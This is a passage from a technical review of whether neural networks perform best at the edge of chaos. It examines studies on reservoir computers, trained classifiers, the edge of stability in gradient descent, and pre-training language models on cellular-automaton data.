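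The Lorenz system has exponents of 0.9, 0 and −14.5, so its dimension is 2 + 0.9/14.5 = 2.06. A reservoir driven by it adds its own exponents. In Carroll's example the largest of these is −3.7, which replaces −14.5 as the third-largest exponent overall and raises the dimension to 2 + 0.9/3.7 = 2.24. (Carroll gives 2.32 because he divides by 2.8, the size of the sum of the first three exponents, instead of by 3.7.) As the reservoir approaches the edge of chaos, its largest exponent rises towards zero and the dimension grows further.

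The reservoir's signals then no longer match the system that drives them, and there may be no continuous function that turns one into the other. The reservoir's memory mixes the present signal with parts of the past that are no longer related to it. With one tanh-based node type, the error started to rise when the spectral radius, a measure of connection strength, passed about 2, although the reservoir stayed stable until 3.2.

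#### The same reservoir on two tasks

Carroll (2020), in *Do Reservoir Computers Work Best at the Edge of Chaos?*, looked for clear cases for and against the hypothesis. The reservoirs again had 100 nodes, but each node followed a cubic polynomial, in either continuous time or discrete steps. In the second task, the reservoirs had to estimate the third variable of a chaotic three-variable map, which updates in discrete steps, from its first variable.

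| Reservoir | Task | Smallest error | What happened near the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous, first setting | Lorenz | at the edge | signals grew more complex, with little rise in dimension |
| Continuous, second setting | Lorenz | away from the edge | dimension rose and the match with the input weakened |
| Discrete | three-variable map | away from the edge | the reservoir responded too slowly |
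| Discrete, same settings apart from the time scale | Lorenz | at the edge | it also slowed, but the mismatch was smaller |

The discrete reservoir is the more informative example because only the signal and the target changed between its two tasks. Near the edge, its memory grew longer and its response slower. It responded too slowly to follow the map's quick changes, but the smoother Lorenz signal required less speed. Signal entropy was highest at the edge in all of these reservoirs, so the highest entropy did not always coincide with the best performance.

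Carroll found these cases by searching random settings for examples of each kind, so they prove that exceptions exist but do not show how common they are. The values of his polynomial nodes have no upper limit, so past the boundary they grow without limit instead of becoming chaotic. A brief burst of growth can cause this even while the average exponent is still negative. Carroll therefore prefers the term "edge of stability" (which has a different meaning in research on training). These reservoirs have no usable chaotic side, so they can test whether performance peaks at the boundary of stability but not how it compares with performance in chaos.

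### Why the boundary can help

Roig, Muñoz and Morales (2026), in *Driven criticality links universal computation and optimal representations*, offer an explanation for why the edge sometimes helps. It starts from a theorem that a polynomial readout can approximate any continuous task arbitrarily closely if different input histories always lead to separate regions of the reservoir's state space. There is no such guarantee if the regions overlap. Sugiura and collaborators had proved the theorem for continuous time, and Roig and colleagues extended it to discrete time.

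In practice, three things can spoil the separation:

- **Forgetting:** with weak internal connections, old inputs leave almost no trace. At ρ = 0 the state depends only on the latest input.
- **Folding:** in an unstable network, small differences grow, but the states cannot leave a bounded space. The network stretches and folds them until histories that have nothing in common end up side by side.
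- **Saturation:** with very strong connections, nodes sit at the flat ends of the tanh curve. When a node's total input is 3, the slope is only about 0.01, so a change in the input hardly registers.

Roig and colleagues measured separation using pairs of similar but distinct groups of input histories. Each group produces a cloud of states, and a pair's score is the distance between the clouds' centres minus the sum of their radii, or zero if the clouds overlap. For example, two clouds with radii of 1 and 2 score 2 if their centres are 5 apart.

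They then varied ρ in a reservoir of 2,000 tanh nodes driven weakly by a Lorenz signal. The average score was highest in a narrow window where the Lyapunov exponent under input was just below zero. Three tasks had their lowest errors in the same window: predicting the next input, recalling an earlier one, and computing an average that gives recent inputs more weight. Roig and colleagues scored these tasks by the worst error on any test sequence. Using its own predictions as input, the reservoir could also forecast the Lorenz system furthest ahead when it was near the edge of chaos.

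Near the boundary, the reservoir's activity also varied in many directions while still responding smoothly to the input. Roig and colleagues ranked the independent directions of variation in the reservoir's state by their variance, and measured how quickly the variance fell from one to the next. When it falls slowly, the readout has more directions to use, but the response to the input can be smooth only if the variance falls at least as fast as a known power law. For the Lorenz signal, the limiting exponent is about 1.95, and the measured exponent came close to it near the boundary.

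The theorem does not prove that a reservoir must be at the edge. Roig and colleagues accept that forgetting, folding and saturation need not strictly violate the separation condition, even though these effects make it useless in practice. The link to the edge comes from their simulations, which used a representative network with one type of node and only tasks based on the Lorenz system.

Closeness to the edge also does not determine how varied a network's activity is. *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* (Xie, Mihalas and Kuśmierz, 2025) compared random networks that have normally distributed weights with random networks that have a few very large weights, as in the brain. The networks with a few very large weights stayed near the edge over a wider range of connection strengths, which would make them easier to tune. But their chaotic activity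 filled fewer dimensions, so it was less varied.

### Where the disagreement lies

In their 2026 review, Jalan and colleagues conclude that reservoir computers do not always perform best at the edge of chaos. They cite Carroll's 2020 paper as evidence. The conclusion holds because one valid counterexample refutes a universal rule, but it doesn't show how often reservoir computers do perform best there.

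Carroll's results partly agree with those of Roig and colleagues, since his random search also found that ordinary tanh reservoirs make their smallest errors close to the edge. Both measured stability under input, so the difference between stability with and without input does not explain where their results differ. The choice of task probably explains part of it, because a long memory helps a reservoir recall an earlier input but makes it worse at following a fast-changing map. The type of node may also matter, although bounded nodes do not guarantee the best performance near the edge, as one of Carroll's tanh-based reservoirs got worse well before it became unstable. Running Carroll's map task on the reservoir of Roig and colleagues would help to separate the effect of the task from that of the node type.

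## Does training bring networks to the edge of chaos?

A reservoir computer stays wherever the experimenter sets it between order and chaos. Training changes the weights of most other networks, so it may move them towards or away from the boundary.

To show that training settles networks at the boundary between order and chaos, an experimenter would start copies of a network on both sides of it, train them, and check that both groups reach it. The networks would have to stay there as training continued, and the result would have to hold for other tasks and architectures. A network that starts ordered and ends chaotic must cross the boundary at some point, even if nothing holds it there, so a crossing alone would not establish the claim. Finding a network near the boundary would not be enough either, because its design may put it there regardless of training.

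### Turning image classifiers into loops

Feng, Zhang and Lai (2020), in *Optimal Machine Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, looked for the boundary between order and chaos in trained image classifiers. An image passes through a classifier only once, so the network has no long-run behaviour that could be ordered or chaotic. They created some by turning most of the network into a loop. They gave a layer near the end of each network as many outputs as the image had pixel values, so that they could feed those outputs back into the first layer as a new image and repeat this hundreds of times. The looped network is ordered if two almost identical images end up in the same state, and chaotic if they stay apart.

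For the smaller networks they located the boundary with the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each of the N outputs responds to a small change in each of the N inputs. Suppose every input carries an independent random error of the same average size. The average squared error of the outputs is then the squared error of the inputs multiplied by

(sum of all squared entries of the Jacobian) / N.

The square root of this factor is the normalised Jacobian norm, which equals 1 at the boundary, as does the factor χ for a single random layer. Feng and colleagues evaluated the norm after 500 passes through the loop, when the state had settled into its attractor, and averaged it over 100 images. The logarithm of the norm approximates the largest Lyapunov exponent, assuming the Jacobian's entries behave like independent random numbers, which is not strictly true of trained networks.

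They repeated the measurement after every epoch, which is one pass through the training images. The images came from either Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, or CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten categories.

| Network | Images | Early in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, two hidden layers | clothing | ordered | crosses the boundary into chaos |
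| Convolutional, five layers | photographs | ordered | crosses the boundary into chaos |
| ResNet, 20 layers | photographs | chaotic | approaches the boundary and moves back and forth across it |
| DenseNet, 16 layers | photographs | chaotic | approaches the boundary and moves back and forth across it |
| DenseNet, 40 layers | photographs | chaotic | stays chaotic |
| The same, with weight decay and dropout | photographs | chaotic | reaches the boundary |

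(ResNets and DenseNets are deep networks with extra connections that bypass layers. Their Jacobians were too expensive to compute, so for them Feng and colleagues mainly measured how far apart two nearly identical images ended up.)

The fully connected network had its lowest test loss, the error on images not used in training, at epoch 7, when the norm was about 1. The convolutional network did best at epoch 5, also close to the boundary. With further training, both networks became chaotic and overfitted, fitting the training images ever more closely while their test loss rose. Networks of other widths and depths gave similar results.

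These two networks crossed the boundary and kept going, so they do not support the claim that networks settle there. The ResNets and the smaller DenseNets support it better, since they approached the boundary and stayed near it. But Feng and colleagues did not start any single architecture on both sides. The networks that started on the chaotic side also had more elaborate designs and training methods, including measures against overfitting, so it is unclear what moved them toward the boundary.

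The 40-layer DenseNet also counts against the performance claim. It reached 92.0% test accuracy while chaotic and 91.9% when weight decay and dropout had brought it to the boundary. Moving it there narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy but did not improve test accuracy.

It is also unclear why the behaviour of a loop should matter to a network that processes each image once. Feng and colleagues argue that a network at the boundary passes the most information from input to output. They illustrate this with the logistic map, x → rx(1 − x), a simple rule that can produce chaos. After repeated steps, its output carries the most information about its input at r ≈ 3.57, where chaos begins. They could not reliably estimate how much information the image classifiers pass from input to output.

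### Weight growth and weight decay

In *Edge of chaos as a guiding principle for modern neural network training*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2021) studied how training moves a network between order and chaos. They used a network simple enough that they could locate the boundary from its weights alone. It has one hidden layer of 784 tanh neurons, one for each pixel of a clothing image, so the layer's output can be fed back as its input in the loop x → tanh(Wx). If the weights average about zero and have variance J²/784, the boundary is at J = 1.

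They started the network in order, at J = 0.5. As long as it stayed ordered, J² grew by the same amount in each epoch:

growth of J² per epoch = D · η / ((1 − α)B).

The learning rate η sets the size of each weight update, and the batch size B is the number of images used for each update. The momentum α determines how much of the previous update carries over into the next. D depends on the network and the data, and was about 12 judging by the values Zhang and colleagues report. With a learning rate of 0.01, no momentum and batches of 32 images, J² would take roughly 200 epochs to grow from 0.25 to 1. Doubling the learning rate and setting the momentum to 0.5 would cut this to about 50. These settings changed how soon the network reached the boundary but had little effect on how well it performed there.

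Test loss was lowest near J = 1. With further training, J² kept growing, though more and more slowly, and the network overfitted.

Weight decay can stop this growth. It shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each update, so its effect on J² increases as J² does. J² levels off when the shrinkage cancels the growth, which according to Zhang and colleagues happens at

J² = D / (4Sλ),

where S is the number of training images (60,000) and λ is the strength of the decay. They tried several strengths:

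| Weight decay λ | Final state | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | chaotic | overfits |
| 0.00009 | at the boundary | highest test accuracy |
| 0.0005 | ordered | underfits |

The formula puts the strength needed to reach the boundary at 0.00005, about half of what the experiment required.

Nothing in this balance makes J = 1 special. According to the formula, doubling the weight decay halves the value of J² at which the network settles, so the experimenter determines that value by choosing the weight decay. The experiment counts against the settling claim, at least for this network, because training alone carried it past the boundary. It supports the performance claim, because the network that ended at the boundary was also the most accurate, but only for one small network and one set of images.

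### Self-attention in a loop

The image classifiers ran as loops only when the researchers measured them. In *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, Tomihari and Karakida (2025) trained networks that loop while doing their task, applying the same self-attention layer 16 times to solve Sudoku puzzles. Self-attention is the central operation of the transformer, the design behind most language models. It represents each element of the input, such as a word fragment, as a list of numbers, and updates each list with a weighted mixture of the others.

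The accurate networks had Lyapunov exponents near zero. The largest exponent was typically about 0.1, which makes a small difference grow about fivefold over 16 passes. In a much longer run, a small disturbance grew exponentially, so these networks are mildly chaotic. Tomihari and Karakida found similar exponents in networks that classified CIFAR-10 photographs and an exponent of about 0.2 in a small language model.

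Much of this comes from the networks' design. Each pass ends with a normalisation layer. When that layer scales the lists of numbers to a tenth of their size, small differences between them shrink to a tenth or less. Only networks with normalisation were highly accurate, and their exponents clustered around zero.

However, the comparison with other designs is uneven. Networks without normalisation were too unstable to train fully, so Tomihari and Karakida trained them for one epoch instead of 100. They also trained a third group for only one epoch. The weights in this group satisfy a symmetry condition that makes the networks settle down and gives them negative exponents. The poor accuracy of both groups may partly reflect their short training. The exponents are also rough estimates from 16 passes on one randomly chosen puzzle.

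A further experiment used only networks with normalisation and varied the number of attention heads, the parallel copies of the self-attention operation within a layer. Networks with one or two heads had lower average exponents and solved fewer puzzles than networks with eight. This modestly supports the performance claim, or at least the idea that too much order hurts performance. None of these comparisons follows a network through training, so they do not test the settling claim.

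### The edge of stability

Training has a stability boundary of its own, which concerns the weights and not the signals inside the network. Gradient descent, the basic method of training, changes each weight by the learning rate η times the slope of the loss, in the downhill direction. Suppose that the loss depends on a single weight and equals ½ax², where x is the weight's distance from its best value and a is the curvature. The slope is ax, so one update changes x to

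x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x.

The error shrinks only if 1 − ηa is between −1 and 1. If the curvature a is positive, this means a must be below 2/η, which is 200 for a learning rate of 0.01.

| Curvature a | Factor per step | Size of the error after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 190 | −0.9 | 0.12 times the original |
| 200 | −1 | unchanged |
| 210 | −1.1 | 6.7 times the original |

The factor is negative because each update overshoots the minimum. A real network has many weights, and its loss has a different curvature in each direction. The largest of these curvatures is called the sharpness. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent diverges if the sharpness is above 2/η.

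Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness of neural networks during training. They computed each update from all the training examples, which removes the randomness of small batches. In one experiment, a network with two hidden layers learned to classify 5,000 photographs at a learning rate of 0.01. Its sharpness rose until it reached 200. The weights then began to oscillate in the sharpest direction, and after about 215 more updates the loss jumped. Training did not diverge, and the loss soon began falling again, with many small rises, while the sharpness stayed at or just above 200.

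Cohen and colleagues call this state the edge of stability. To test whether the learning rate was limiting the sharpness, they reduced the rate partway through a run, which raised the threshold from 200 to 300. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and leveled off at about 300.

Cohen and colleagues found the same pattern in eleven fully connected and convolutional networks, a transformer language model, and standard image classifiers. The pattern is hard to avoid in practice. In one of the image classifiers, sharpness would rise from about 6 to 2,228 if the learning rate were small enough not to limit it. Keeping sharpness below the threshold throughout training would take at least 16,622 updates, while a learning rate of 0.16 trained the network in 329. Sharpness rises less in very wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks, and Cohen and colleagues do not know why it rises.

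#### How training corrects itself

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained why the weights do not diverge. Let x be the displacement of the weights in the sharpest direction, and let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. In simplified form, each update changes them to

x → −(1 + ηy)x

y → y + η(α − βx²/2),

where α is the rate at which ordinary training raises the sharpness and β is the strength of the correction. They produce a cycle:

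1. While x is small, the sharpness rises steadily.
2. Once y is positive, each swing in x is larger than the one before. With η = 0.01 and y = 10, for example, x grows by 10% per update, as in the last row of the table above.
3. When x² exceeds 2α/β, the correction outweighs α and the sharpness falls.
4. Once y is negative, the swings shrink and the cycle begins again.

The correction arises because the curvature of a real loss varies with the weights. When the weights swing between x and −x across a valley, their average loss exceeds the loss at the bottom by about half the sharpness times x². Gradient descent therefore also pushes them along the valley to where it is wider. As a result, training approximately minimises the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. The analysis assumes that training keeps raising the sharpness and that only one direction is unstable at a time.

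It also describes only what happens near the threshold. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, gives a reason why training should get there in the first place. If an update moves the weights by a distance d, and r is a weighted average of the curvature along the way, the loss falls by ½d²(2/η − r). Adding up all the updates gives

sum of d²(2/η − r) = 2 × (starting loss − final loss).

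The loss cannot fall below its minimum, which limits the right-hand side. If the sum of squared distances on the left grows without limit, the average of r, weighted by d², must therefore approach 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.01, 2/η is 200. If the loss then falls from 2 to 0, the average curvature is 160 when the squared distances add up to 0.1, and 196 when they add up to 1.

The argument is informative only when the weights travel far enough. On a gently curved quadratic loss, gradient descent can reach the minimum while the curvature stays well below 2/η, because its updates soon become tiny. Litman also notes that the theorem does not predict how long training stays near the threshold. The theorem requires a smooth loss, which excludes networks with the common ReLU activation unless one smooths the activation.

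#### Training with small batches

Most training computes each update from a small random batch of examples, and the sharpness then tends to stay below 2/η. Cohen and colleagues found that it does not always settle at a fixed value. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, extended the self-correction model to this case. The randomness of the batches keeps adding to the swings in x, so the correction would win at the old threshold. The sharpness therefore comes to rest lower, at a distance of

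ηβσ²/(4α)

below 2/η, where σ² is the variance of the noise in the sharpest direction. Smaller batches are noisier and so give lower sharpness, and the gap disappears when every update uses all the data. Liao and colleagues report that the formula agrees with measurements on several kinds of image classifier.

A different quantity, batch sharpness, does settle at 2/η with small batches. It is the average curvature of a batch's own loss in the direction of that batch's gradient. Andreyev and Beneventano identified and named it in 2025.

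### Two boundaries compared

The edge of stability meets most of the requirements for settling. The sharpness rises to the threshold from below and stays there, in many architectures and on many tasks. When it starts above the threshold, training can jump to a flatter region instead of diverging, as Lewkowycz and collaborators found in 2020. But this boundary is different from the edge of chaos:

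| | Edge of chaos | Edge of stability |
|---|---|---|
| What differs slightly at the start | two signals in the same network | two sets of weights in the same training process |
| Where the boundary lies | signal differences neither grow nor shrink | the sharpness equals 2/η |
| Effect of halving the learning rate, with the weights unchanged | none | the threshold doubles |
| What lies beyond it | chaos | growing swings, which training usually corrects |

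The edge of stability therefore resembles the settling claim but is not evidence for it. Damian and colleagues describe the behaviour of the weights there as "far from being chaotic". The edge of stability and the edge of chaos could still be related, since the weights determine both the sharpness and how signals spread. Recording the sharpness and the Jacobian norm in the same training run would show whether they reach their thresholds together.

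#### Effects on learning

Training at the edge of stability helps a network learn some things better than others. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, trained networks to tell cars from trucks and split each run in two when it reached the edge. They kept the learning rate the same in one branch and halved it in the other, which doubled the stability threshold and took that branch away from the edge for a time. To compare the branches fairly, they measured time as the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate.

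The branch at the edge of chaos made faster progress on images far from their class average and on ordinary images with the wrong label, but slower progress on typical images and those near the border between cars and trucks. Learning wrong labels faster is not generally an advantage, so this result does not straightforwardly support the performance claim.

The images that benefited had gradients that pointed in the sharpest direction and stayed large. To test this, Kwag and colleagues moved the unusual images just as far from the class average but in random directions, so that their gradients no longer pointed the same way. Most of the advantage disappeared. The overall pattern also appeared in other architectures, but it weakened as the number of classes grew.

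**Chaotic training.** At unusually large learning rates, the weights can behave chaotically for a while. In *Leveraging chaos in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025), Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa report a range of rates at which networks with nearly identical starting weights moved apart exponentially but still learned. Networks reached an acceptable test accuracy fastest in this range, and the result held broadly across several tasks and architectures. This supports a version of the performance claim that applies to training itself, but not the settling claim, because the experimenters set the learning rate.

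### The parallel claim about brains

Many neuroscientists have proposed that brains also operate near a critical point. In 2003, John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz recorded bursts of activity in slices of rat cortex and found that burst sizes followed a power law and that each active site triggered about one other on average. Feng and colleagues regard this as an example of their own boundary. But Jonathan Touboul and Alain Destexhe showed in 2010 that random processes without a critical point can produce similar power laws, and Viola Priesemann and colleagues concluded in 2014, from recordings in several species, that brains stay slightly below the critical point. This critical point also separates activity that dies out from activity that keeps spreading, which need not coincide with the boundary between order and chaos. Even if a brain is close to the critical point, its inherited structure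 might be the reason, so such recordings do not show that learning moved it there.

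## Training language models on data from the edge of chaos

Another version of the performance claim is that a model gains the most transferable skills from data produced at the edge of chaos, regardless of the model's own dynamics. The reasoning is that ordered data contains little to learn and chaotic data looks like noise. This idea is close to epiplexity, Finzi and colleagues' measure of learnable structure.

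Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, tested the claim with elementary cellular automata. They conjecture that "creating intelligence may require only exposure to complexity".

### One model for each automaton

The researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, on the output of each rule. Each simulation started from a random row and ran for 1,000 steps. They cut windows of 60 successive rows, each 100 cells wide, from each simulation. They changed GPT-2's input and output layers so that it read a whole row at a time and predicted the next one or, in some versions, the row five steps ahead.

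They scored the complexity of each rule's output in four ways:

- Lempel–Ziv complexity counts the distinct substrings in the output.
- Compression complexity measures how well zlib, a standard compressor, can shrink the output.
- The Lyapunov exponent here is a version adapted to automata.
- Krylov complexity, which comes from quantum physics, measures how quickly information spreads through a system's space of states.

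They also grouped the rules by Wolfram's classes.

Zhang and colleagues then froze each trained model and trained only new input and output layers on four new tasks, much as only the readout is trained in a reservoir computer. Two of the tasks tested reasoning. The easy one was to continue a sequence of squares that changed colour in a fixed order, while the hard one used shapes that changed colour, rotated and moved at the same time. The other two were to predict the next move in chess games between strong players and to find the best moves in Nim, a game in which players take turns removing objects from heaps.

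Most models eventually solved the reasoning tasks almost perfectly, so their score on these tasks is efficiency, or 1 divided by the number of epochs needed to reach 80% accuracy. An efficiency of 0.008 means 125 epochs, and 0.002 means 500. The threshold for Nim was 20%, which most models never passed. The score for chess is final accuracy.

This table gives the correlation between each complexity measure and the score. The last column gives the number of models used for each correlation, inferred from the published p-values because the paper does not report it.

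| Task | Lempel–Ziv | Compression | Lyapunov exponent | Krylov | Models (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy reasoning | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 100 |
| Hard reasoning | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.08 (not significant) | 0.61 | 76 |
| Chess | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.28 (not significant) | 0.54 | 34 |
| Nim | 0.63 | – | – | – | 45 |

Squaring the correlations shows that a linear relationship with Lempel–Ziv complexity accounts for about 54% of the variation in efficiency on the easy task but only 15% on the hard one.

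Zhang and colleagues plot the scores of individual rules without printing the values, so the ranges given here are approximate. Efficiency ranged from roughly 0.002 to 0.008 on the easy reasoning task and from roughly 0.0001 to 0.0007 on the hard one. Chess accuracy ranged only from about 18% to 20.5%. On both reasoning tasks, uniform rules such as 168 and periodic rules such as 179 did worse on average than chaotic rules such as 22 and complex rules such as 110. In chess, class 4 (complex) rules did best. Three chaotic rules, 105, 146 and 150, did poorly on hard reasoning and chess.

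### A peak or a general rise?

The correlations do not show what Zhang and colleagues take to be their main result, that performance peaks at intermediate complexity. If five rules of increasing complexity scored 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, the correlation would be zero. Lempel–Ziv complexity ranks noise highest, so a correlation of 0.73 means that the rules with the most random-looking output generally did well on the easy task. Zhang and colleagues also calculated distance correlations, which can detect curved relationships but do not show whether a curve rises or falls.

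The Lyapunov exponent is the measure closest to the definition of the edge of chaos. On the easy task, efficiency tended to rise with the exponent, a trend that favours chaotic rules over rules near the boundary. On hard reasoning and chess, the correlations were too weak to distinguish a peak from no relationship.

The case for a decline at the chaotic end therefore rests on a few exceptions and on chess. Zhang and colleagues suggest that rules such as 105, 146 and 150 may be too random to predict. But the current row completely determines the next one under every elementary rule. Under rule 150, a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of the three cells in its neighbourhood are 1, and rule 105 always gives the opposite answer. If two of the three cells are known and the third is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the outcome is still a coin toss. A network that has worked out only part of either rule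 therefore gains nothing, which could make both hard to learn for reasons unrelated to chaos. (Rule 146 does not have this property.)

In chess, the advantage of class 4 rests on a small sample, and the scores are only a few percentage points apart. Some of the rules are also duplicates, because exchanging 0s and 1s turns rule 110 into rule 137 and rule 168 into rule 234. Zhang and colleagues present all four as separate examples, so their eight representative rules amount to six. This duplication especially affects class 4, because the elementary rules usually assigned to it form only about four distinct groups.

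The study also misreports earlier evidence. It cites the 1993 repetition of Packard's experiment as evidence that rules near the edge of chaos are more capable of complex tasks, but none of the rules that evolved in that experiment lay in the critical regions.

### Controls and task difficulty

The baseline was a transformer with random weights, frozen in the same way. Comparing against it shows whether training on an automaton helps at all, but not whether training on an unrelated prediction task would help as much.

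A second control shuffled the order of the rows, which kept the patterns within each row but removed the connection between successive rows. Models trained on the shuffled data took longer to learn the easy task, and two never reached 80%, so the order of the rows matters. This test covered eight rules, or five if rules that differ only by mirroring or swapping 0s and 1s are counted as one.

The amount of training is harder to rule out as an explanation. Training stopped when a model no longer improved on new data, and more complex rules generally took longer to reach that point. The correlation between a rule's complexity and the amount of data needed was 0.39 for a version of GPT-2 with 85 million parameters and 0.71 for a model with 67,000 parameters. Models trained on complex rules may have done better partly because they trained for longer. A fairer comparison would give every model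 the same number of updates.

Models trained to predict one step ahead generally did better on the new task than models trained to predict five, even though predicting five steps is harder. Difficulty alone therefore does not explain the results. Both groups of models were trained on the same rules, so the complexity of the automata cannot account for this difference either.

### Complex solutions to simple rules

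Every elementary rule has a trivial solution, which is to learn its eight-entry table and apply it to the current row. Earlier rows aren't needed to predict the next one. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that models trained on complex output learned more complex solutions that also use earlier rows, while models trained on simple output mostly learned trivial ones. They suggest that learning to use earlier rows is what transfers to other tasks.

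As evidence, they measured the attention weight that each row received in a prediction. The average weight on the last ten rows rose with Lempel–Ziv complexity (a correlation of 0.66). With rule 168, the model attended little to any of the ten rows. With rule 179, whose output alternates between two patterns, it attended to every other row. With rules 22 and 110, it attended more to recent rows.

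The average attention weight over the last ten rows is weak evidence that a model uses history, because those rows include the current one. Attention weights add up to 1, so a model that spread its attention evenly over 60 rows would give each about 0.017. If it attended only to the current row, as the trivial solution requires, the average over the last ten would be 0.1. The measured averages ranged from about 0.02 to 0.08, so a higher value shows more attention to recent rows but not necessarily to past ones. The separate weights for each row are more informative, but a model can attend to a row without its prediction depending on it. A direct test of that dependence would be to replace the earlier rows with noise and check whether the predictions change.

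### Automata as preparation for language

In 2026 several groups tested using data from automata to prepare models for ordinary language training. The model first learns to predict this synthetic data, a stage researchers call pre-pretraining, and then trains on text with all of its weights free to change.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, used automata on a 12-by-12 grid with ten cell states. A small neural network with random weights served as the update rule, and each training sequence had a different rule, so the model had to work out the rule from the sequence itself. After 164 million tokens of this data, models with 1.6 to 3 billion parameters reached 4–6% lower perplexity on text, mathematics and code. (Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next token. A value of 14 corresponds to a choice between 14 equally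 likely options.)

Lee and colleagues also varied the complexity of the automata, measured as the gzipped size of the output relative to its original size. The best level depended on the target:

| Target | Compressed size of the target itself | Best automata |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 60–70% | above 50%, the highest band tested |
| Computer code | 32% | 30–40% |

They propose matching the complexity of the synthetic data to that of the target. If they are right, no single point between order and chaos is best for every task. But two targets are little evidence for a general principle, and the results for web text show no decline at the upper end. A further complication is that automata with two cell states produced simpler data on average than those with 10 or 15, but their benefit kept growing with more data after the benefit of the others had levelled off.

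*Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (Veitsman, Mayer Martins et al., 2026) compared language models trained first on data from moderately complex cellular automata, which had 16 cell states, with models trained first on noisier ones that had 256. The models were then trained on English, Dutch and Chinese. The moderately complex automata gave a lasting reduction in loss, while the advantage of the noisier ones disappeared after 220 million tokens of text. This fits the idea that too much disorder hurts. But the study included no very simple automata, so it cannot show that the benefit peaks at intermediate complexity. Random numbers also gave a small, consistent benefit, which suggests that noise alone does not explain why the advantage of the 256-state automata did not last.

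Training on the noisy automata changed the models' weights a great deal but did not help with language, which suggests that not just any long or demanding first stage of training would help. Music and artificial grammars reduced loss at least as much as the better automata, and English Wikipedia helped far more than any of them. On language benchmarks, the moderately complex automata improved scores by less than one percentage point, too little to rule out chance.

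#### Does the benefit survive better controls?

Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, repeated one of Lee and colleagues' experiments and found a 5.4% improvement in perplexity. They then initialised the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token, with smaller random numbers. This improved the model that had no pre-pretraining by 9.0%, and pre-pretraining on automata no longer gave an advantage.

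Lee and colleagues had tried to rule out an effect of initialisation. Models trained on their automata outperformed a model whose starting weights imitated some simple statistics of a trained network. The automata-trained models also had 22 times as many attention heads that look for earlier occurrences of the current token as a randomly initialised model. These checks suggest that the models learned something from the automata, but they do not show that a well-initialised model would lack it after training on text.

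Stern and colleagues did find that adding a synthetic stage improved results when only 50 or 100 million tokens of text were available, even with the best initialisation. With a billion tokens, the benefit disappeared. For the same total amount of computation, using synthetic data never gave a lower loss on text than training on text alone, even when that meant repeating the same 100 million tokens.

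This conflicts with Lee and colleagues' finding that 164 million tokens of automata prepared a model better than 1.6 billion tokens of text. The results may differ because earlier studies reset the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, between the two stages, even when both used text. Stern and colleagues found that this reset made the text-only model worse, so they trained that model without interruption.

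*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion, using benchmark scores instead of loss. The researchers tested models with up to 7 billion parameters, mostly using sequences of interleaved brackets, with automata as one of three synthetic alternatives. The benefits persisted in the larger models, but only for synthetic tasks that improved long-range retrieval, such as repeating a list of nouns from earlier in a text. If that explains the gains, an automaton's complexity matters only to the extent that predicting the automaton requires looking far back in the sequence. Stern and colleagues point out that this study, like earlier ones, did not vary the initialisation.

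Neither study compared automata of different complexity, so it is unclear whether the difference Lee and colleagues found between text and code would remain with a better initialisation.
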